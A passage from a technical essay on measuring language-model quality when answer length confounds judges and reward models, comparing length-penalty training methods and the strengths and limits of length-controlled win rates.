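| GR3, strongest | 25.72 | 2,140 |
| GRLC, main setting | 29.14 | 2,877 |
| GRLC, strongest | 26.65 | 2,236 |

At their main settings, all three methods cut length by about 32%. QGLAS kept 102% of the quality gain from training without length control, GR3 kept 75.5% and GRLC kept 74.9%. For GLM-4.7-Flash, they kept 98.4%, 70.2% and 68.3%, respectively.

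On Qwen3-4B, the main QGLAS policy dominates the policy trained without length control. Each GR3 and GRLC policy is also dominated by at least one QGLAS policy, except the two at the strongest settings, whose outputs are shorter than those of any QGLAS policy. The researchers repeated the main settings with three random seeds, and QGLAS led both GR3 and GRLC by at least 2 points each time. They trained each GLM policy only once.

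Reversed advantages explain some of GR3's quality loss. When the researchers cancelled the updates that GR3 had reversed, it kept 86.8% of the quality gain instead of 75.5%, at about the same length.

At its strongest setting here, GR3 cut the length by 49% and kept only 45% of the gain, while its original paper, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, reports a similar cut with no loss. The two papers used different models and tests, and the QGLAS paper did follow GR3's own rule for choosing the strength. I would still want to see both methods tuned by someone who had developed neither.

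The average also doesn't show how results differed between tests. Training without length control raised the creative writing score from 16.5 to 48.2, which accounted for 91% of the total gain. The main QGLAS policy kept 102% of the total gain, but it didn't match the uncontrolled policy on every test. It scored 2.3 points higher on creative writing, 0.6 lower on hard prompts and 0.9 lower on IFBench.

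On hard prompts, the QGLAS and GRLC curves cross. GRLC scored 20.90 at 6,332 tokens and QGLAS scored 20.87 at 6,382. At shorter lengths QGLAS was ahead, with 19.33 at 4,503 tokens against GRLC's 16.93 at 4,345. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.4 on this test, so the crossing could be noise, but QGLAS's lead at short lengths is too large to be noise.

### Plotting correctness against tokens

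IFBench checks by program whether an answer follows its instructions, so a judge's preference for length can't affect the score. These are the Qwen3-4B results from *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*:

| Policy | IFBench score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.22 | 2,548 |
| No length control | 26.89 | 2,834 |
| QGLAS, main setting | 25.96 | 1,432 |
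| GR3, main setting | 25.07 | 1,403 |
| GRLC, main setting | 24.78 | 1,517 |
| QGLAS, strongest | 24.22 | 1,037 |

The original model dominates the policy trained without length control, because training made the outputs longer and worse at following instructions, even though it raised the average across the three tests. The reward model seems to be the cause, since the same training with either of two other reward sources raised the IFBench score to about 33. Cutting the length afterwards lowered scores fairly little. The strongest QGLAS setting used 63% fewer tokens than the uncontrolled policy and scored 2.7 points lower.

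The choice of test can change the shape of the curve. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, using four seeds for each. Outputs on ordinary chat prompts averaged 204, 188 and 170 tokens, respectively. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed at 61% to 62%. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 52% and then 41%. A plot of MMLU alone would not have shown this decline.

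For a model that reasons at length before answering, an evaluator can draw a whole curve from one set of outputs. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer to problem $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The share of problems the policy solves within a budget of $b$ tokens is

$$A(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\mathbf 1[L_i\le b]$$

where $\mathbf 1[L_i\le b]$ is 1 if the output fits the budget and 0 if it doesn't. This is the accuracy a developer would get by stopping the policy after $b$ tokens without warning it. A policy that knew its budget might do better, since it could choose a shorter method.

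A budget curve includes every problem in the denominator and counts a problem as a failure if the policy hasn't solved it within $b$ tokens. This avoids the selection problem in *Sample More to Think Less*, where one policy gave short answers only to easy problems.

### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

The token counts in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* include the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Users often don't see this reasoning, and judges usually compare only the final answers. Two policies matched on total tokens can therefore still give the judge answers of different lengths.

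Suppose policy C writes 3,600 tokens of reasoning and a 600-token answer, while policy D writes 2,100 tokens of reasoning and a 750-token answer. D uses 32% fewer tokens in total, but its visible answer is 25% longer. If the judge tends to score longer answers higher, the extra 150 answer tokens may raise D's score, and D may appear to have become more efficient without losing quality.

Total tokens matter to a developer who pays for computation, while the length of the visible answer affects reading time and the judge's bias. An evaluator should plot quality against each. C gives the shorter answer but D uses fewer total tokens, so if their quality is equal, which one dominates depends on the measure of length.

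## When length control removes real quality

A length-controlled win rate removes any advantage that correlates with length. That is right if the extra words are padding, but it hides a real improvement if users needed them. A plot of quality against length lets readers decide how much the extra words are worth.

Many researchers treat the corrected score as the true measure of quality. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models to write concisely, describes a model's drop under AlpacaEval's length control as a measure of how much its score was "riding length rather than quality". The argument behind this reading has three premises and a conclusion:

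1. Making answers longer changes the judge's verdicts.
2. That change has nothing to do with quality.
3. A length term in a regression, or matching answers by length, removes that change and nothing else.
4. The difference that remains is therefore a difference in quality.

### One set of votes, two explanations

Suppose an evaluator compares a new policy with a baseline on 200 prompts. On 100 of them, the two policies' answers are equally long and the new policy wins 50. On the other 100, the new policy's answers are twice as long as the baseline's and it wins 80. Its overall win rate is 65%.

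The evaluator fits a logistic regression with an intercept $a$ and a length slope $b$, where $z$ is 0 for answers of equal length and 1 for answers twice as long:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{new policy wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})} = a + bz$$

The fit is perfect, with $a=0$ and $b=\log(80/20)\approx 1.39$. Setting $z$ to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%, so the new policy's lead disappears.

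Suppose one of the prompts with longer answers asks how to turn off the water to a house. The baseline's answer is to close the main stop valve. The new policy might add that every homeowner should know how to do this and that water damage is expensive, or it might add that the valve is often under the kitchen sink and closes clockwise. If the judge rates both additions equally, the votes and the regression are the same in either case. But the first addition is padding, so 50% is a fair score, while the second helps people find the valve, so 65% describes the new policy better.

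Other ways of holding length equal don't settle whether the longer answers were better. Comparing only answers of similar length leaves the first 100 prompts, where the win rate is 50%. Asking the new policy to write as little as the baseline might also give about 50%, because it would have to leave out the directions to the valve. The regression could therefore be right about what would happen at the baseline's length without measuring the quality of the longer answers.

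A length-controlled estimate of the new policy's quality at the baseline's length could also be wrong if the new policy is better at the kinds of question it answers at length.

Length correction can change a published score. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, the QGLAS policy scored 20.40 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts with standard scoring and 17.30 with Arena-Hard's own length correction. Both scores come from the same answers and judge's decisions, so we can't tell from those which score is fairer.

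### How far length itself changes verdicts

Asking a model for more detail can raise its win rate considerably, but it changes the content of the answers as well as their length. Repeating existing text is a better test of length alone. Stiennon and colleagues had their reward models compare a Reddit post's title with the same title written twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only 58.4%.

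They also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. This time the smaller model did badly, preferring the original summary only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger model. Neither model consistently preferred longer summaries, so the content of the added text matters.

A defender of length control can reply that developers don't need to add meaningless text to benefit from length, because they can train a policy to write more without specifying what the extra text should contain. *Brevity is the Soul* cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of preference training's improvement over the supervised baseline.

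The experiment supports the first premise in the form that matters for evaluation, since training a policy to write more changed the verdicts. It is also good evidence that the policy had learned little from training with the ordinary reward model besides writing more. But it doesn't show that the extra text was worthless, because a policy that has to write more may well add true and relevant things it had previously left out.

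### Length as a carrier of information

The second premise, that the effect of length isn't quality, conflicts with a theory of win rates proposed by Hu and colleagues. They divide the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, as a judge $e$ sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the chance that the judge will accept the answer given qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. It doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which is measured by conditional entropy and grows with length.

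To test the first part, they prompted GPT-4 to write biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers while keeping the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. All four kinds lost to the ordinary answers more often than they won, and answers prompted to be logical did better. For the second part, they used their comparison of detailed, ordinary and concise answers, whose prompts didn't ask for any change in desirability. The more detailed answers won each comparison.

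Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects win rates mainly by adding information. They define quality to include information, so comparing models at equal length also removes some of the difference in quality. Yet they call length an extraneous factor and designed AdapAlpaca to compare responses of similar length.

AdapAlpaca is useful because it measures how well a policy uses its words. Two 300-word answers can contain very different amounts of information, and under AdapAlpaca the denser one can win. But the method gives a policy no credit for covering more by writing more.

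The formula is also doubtful because adding the two parts implies that extra information is worth the same in a good answer as in a bad one. More detailed directions to the wrong valve, for example, only waste more of the reader's time. The experiments also can't show how much of the added information was useful, since entropy doesn't distinguish facts from falsehoods.

### What people change when they improve a summary

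Human edits provide better evidence that length can reflect real quality. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with minimal changes. Other labelers then compared each edited summary with the original, and the reward models scored both.

| Edited summary | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the original | 76.2% | 66.0% |
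| Longer than the original | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

The paper doesn't give the share of edits that made a summary longer, but the averages imply it. If $p$ is that share, then

$$76.2(1-p)+88.6p=85.6$$

and $p$ is about 0.76. The reward model's figures give the same answer. The labelers' task was to improve the summaries, not to lengthen them, and about three quarters of their edits made the summaries longer.

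These summaries were usually under 48 tokens, so they often left out something important. The labelers' instructions also listed six qualities, with capturing the essence of the post first and being concise fifth. People editing a 600-word chatbot answer might mostly cut text.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the preference for length is a mistake. Suppose that shortening and lengthening edits improved the summaries equally. For human judges, the improvement then raised the log-odds of an edit winning by 1.61, while lengthening added 0.44 and shortening subtracted 0.44. An edit that left the length unchanged would win about 83% of the time. For the reward model, the figures are 1.39 for the improvement and 0.72 for length.

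On this calculation, the reward model gave length about 1.6 times as much weight as people did. The excess is hard to defend in a model meant to predict people's choices. The weight people gave length may reflect a bias, or adding a missing fact may usually improve a summary more than deleting a needless one. Controlling fully for length would remove this weight along with the excess.

### Separating filler from completeness

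*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five language-model judges could tell useful length from filler. For 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts. For another 25, Soumik cut thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, at a sentence boundary, keeping about 40% of each. A model that judges content should be indifferent to the expansion or dislike it, and should prefer the complete answer to the cut one.

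The expansion score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the complete answer.

| Judge | Expansion score | Preferred the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

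The last column alone proves little, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%. But such a judge would also have an expansion score of +1, and no judge came close to that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at +0.40, chose the longer answer in at most 70% of the expansion pairs, but it chose the complete answer every time. Even the judges that clearly favored longer answers apparently responded to content too.

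With 50 pairs, the scores have a standard error of about 0.14, so neither GPT-4o's score nor Claude Sonnet 4's clearly differs from zero. In 16 of those pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one. Some readers may also find elaboration helpful even if it contains no new facts.

The judge's prompt also matters. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria, and ran each comparison in both orders, GPT-4o's expansion score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14. An evaluator should therefore test the judge with the prompt used in the real comparison. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, so newer judges need separate tests.

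### What the length coefficient includes

Even if part of the judge's preference for length is a mistake, the third premise requires the correction to remove only that part. Let $u$ be the amount of useful content that the new policy adds, and suppose the log-odds of its winning are

$$\theta + \gamma z + \delta u$$

Here $\theta$ is the new policy's advantage at equal length and content, $\gamma$ is the judge's preference for length itself, and $\delta$ is the value the judge places on useful content. If useful content grows in proportion to length, so that $u=\kappa z$, the regression can't separate the two effects. Its length slope is $\gamma+\delta\kappa$, so setting $z$ to zero removes the credit for useful content along with the preference for length.

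In the 200-prompt example, the slope of 1.39 could come entirely from $\gamma$, entirely from $\delta\kappa$, or from both. More votes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help determine how much comes from each. To determine that, the evaluator has to measure the useful content separately.

In mathematics, the effect of length can be separated from the effect of quality because someone can label each step of a solution as right or wrong. *CoLD* (2025) uses this for process reward models, which score individual steps. It treats correctness and step length as separate causes of the score, estimates the effect of length with correctness held constant, and subtracts only that effect. Answers to open-ended questions have no such labels, so a regression on length alone will usually also remove some of the score that reflects the quality of the content.

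Erring towards removing too much of the length effect makes sense for a public leaderboard, where entrants tune their models to the score and will exploit any remaining reward for length. It is less convincing for a developer choosing between two policies in private, because overcorrecting could lead them to reject the better one.

### What remains at equal length

The difference that remains after length control can be attributed to quality only if the judge has no other faults. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested GPT-4o as a judge of answers to questions about images. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. This 59-point gap measures how strongly the judge favors information over correctness.

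When the comparison included only pairs whose answers were about equally long, the gap for GPT-4o fell to 44.6 points. Across four judges and two test sets, the gap in these pairs ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points.

In one example, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. The name isn't visible, and one answer correctly says so. The other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The model judging the answers chose the invented name, although it answered correctly when asked the question directly. It could make this mistake even if both answers had the same number of words.

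Length matching reduced the gap in every case, so it was worth doing. But a policy that has learned to make confident, specific claims would keep much of its unfair advantage, which would look like quality in its length-controlled win rate.

### When the shorter answer is better

Extra text can also make an answer worse for the reader without making it less accurate. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models keep to the perspective a user asked for, notes that readers need effort and memory to work out which parts of a long answer are relevant, and that longer answers cost more and take longer to produce.

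Hu and colleagues give an example in which human judges and GPT-4 disagreed. The instruction was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 voted for an answer that discussed context and the use of language for several hundred words, while people voted for the more concise reference. A plain win rate based on GPT-4's votes would count this as a win for the long answer.

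Length control only partly corrects a judge's bias toward longer answers. Suppose that two policies' answers contain the same useful information, but one policy writes twice as much. The judge picks the longer answers 60% of the time, while users would pick them only 40% of the time because they take longer to read. A perfect length correction lowers the longer policy's score from 60% to 50%, which removes the judge's bias but still doesn't count the time that shorter answers save users.

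An evaluator who wants to reward brevity has to penalize length or tell the judge to prefer the shorter of two equally useful answers. It also helps to know how short a good answer can be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a set of prompts that need only a short answer. Each prompt has a reference answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user, and the benchmark measures how much longer a model's answer is.

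By design, YapBench measures verbosity separately from correctness, so a one-word wrong answer would look ideal. It is useful only alongside a test of correctness. Together, the two can identify a policy that gives the same correct answers as another in half the words. A plain win rate could easily rank that shorter policy second.

### Tests that separate padding from content

In the 200-prompt example, the evaluator needs to know why the new policy won 80 of the 100 prompts on which it wrote more. These are the results to expect if only one explanation is true:

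| Test | If the extra text is padding | If users need the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler to the baseline's answers | The new policy's lead shrinks | The lead stays |
| Delete sentences at random from the new policy's answers | Few answers lose anything important | Many answers become incomplete |
| Count correct facts or required steps | The policies score about the same | The new policy scores higher |
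| Group prompts by the length they need | The new policy wins even where a short answer is enough | It wins mainly where a long answer is needed |
| Request short or long answers at random | Long answers win more votes but are no more useful | Long answers win more votes and are more useful |

Adding filler works only if the filler resembles what the new policy writes. Judges may reject repeated paragraphs but still reward a polite introduction and a general warning. A language model can write more realistic filler, but it may also correct typos or change the tone of the original answer.

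Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with such side effects by rewriting each answer twice. To measure the effect of length on a reward model $R$, the evaluator would have a language model lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result again. The estimate is the average of

$$R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened})$$

If the rewriting model corrects typos whenever it edits, both rewritten versions have corrected typos, so the corrections don't affect the comparison between them. Comparing the lengthened version with the original would mix the effect of the corrections with the effect of length.

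The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these effects add to the reward independently of the attribute being tested. The first assumption may not hold for length, because a model told to shorten an answer may delete a fact, while a model told to lengthen one may invent a fact. An evaluator should check that both versions contain the same facts before comparing their scores.

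A filler test can also support a partial correction. Suppose the judge prefers an answer doubled in length with filler 60% of the time, so $\gamma$ is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. Subtracting only this from the 1.39 in the example leaves 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% win rate on the prompts with longer answers. The new policy's overall score would be about 61%, between the plain 65% and the length-controlled 50%. This assumes the judge reacts to the policy's own padding as it does to the test filler.

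Deleting sentences at random avoids having to decide in advance which ones matter. If four sentences of a ten-sentence answer are essential, deleting one at random spoils the answer 40% of the time, compared with 10% if only one is essential. People should then check whether the shortened answer still does what was asked, because a judge comparing it with the original may mark it down only for a broken transition.

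Counting facts or steps is the most direct test, as long as the evaluator lists the required ones before seeing the answers and counts errors too. A pair of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues shows why errors matter. A woman posted about her wedding, including her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses. One summary covered both the dresses and the problems with her bridal party, but claimed she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

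A checklist can miss qualities that experts notice. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers evaluated legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, their preferences matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, but their scores on detailed checklists matched it only 54.2% of the time. If the better pieces were also longer, a preference for length could explain some of this difference. Still, a policy whose longer outputs earn no extra checklist points may have added more than padding.

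For tasks with right answers, the evaluator can test the judge before using it. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning, making the correct reasoning longer in some pairs and shorter in others. The hardest pairs set a bare correct answer against a long, well-organized wrong one. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of pair exposes a judge that always picks the longer answer, which would still get half of a balanced set right.

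Evaluators can group prompts by the length they need by writing a minimal sufficient answer to each one, as in YapBench, before seeing either policy's answers. Grouping by the lengths of the policies' own answers would be circular, since a policy that pads everything would make every prompt appear to need a long answer. The minimal answer also depends on the reader, since a plumber may only need "close the stop valve", while a new tenant also needs to know where the valve is.

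Randomizing the requested length removes the link between length and type of prompt. For each prompt, the evaluator flips a coin to decide whether to ask the new policy for a short answer or a long one, then groups the answers by requested length and compares the groups. Grouping them by actual length would bring the link back, because policies may miss the requested length more often on some kinds of prompt.

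If the new policy wins equally often when asked for short and long answers, greater length probably wasn't why it won. If the long answers win more often, length matters, but the evaluator still has to check their facts or steps to see whether they deserved the extra wins. A reasonable plan is to randomize the requested length on all prompts and have people check a sample of the answers.

### Tasks for which equal length is fair

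Whether equal length is a fair condition depends mostly on who or what determines how long an answer should be.

| Task | Is equal length fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, advertisements and text for a fixed space | Yes | The publisher sets the length in advance |
| Translation | Usually | The source text largely determines the length |
| Simple factual questions | Usually | A short answer is enough, and more text rarely helps |
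| Summaries | At a length the reader has chosen | Readers differ in how much detail they want |
| Instructions and medical advice | Often not | Leaving out a step or warning can make the answer useless or dangerous |
| Computer programs and proofs | No | Each must be long enough to work |
| Legal document review | No | The documents determine how much there is to report |

In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the model must produce a detailed chart of every harm alleged in a witness's testimony, in the witness's own words. If one policy finds 12 harms and another finds 5, matching their lengths would remove the main reason to prefer the first. The lawyers' checklists handle length better because a document gains points for including what it should and loses them for irrelevant material.

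Most chat benchmarks mix different kinds of tasks, so a single length correction will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. It makes sense to report results separately for prompts that need short answers and prompts that need long ones. If a developer can report only one win rate, the plain rate is the better starting point for prompts that ask for instructions or programs, and the length-controlled rate is the better one for simple questions.

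When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, the evaluator does not need to correct accuracy for length and can report the number of tokens beside it as a measure of compute.
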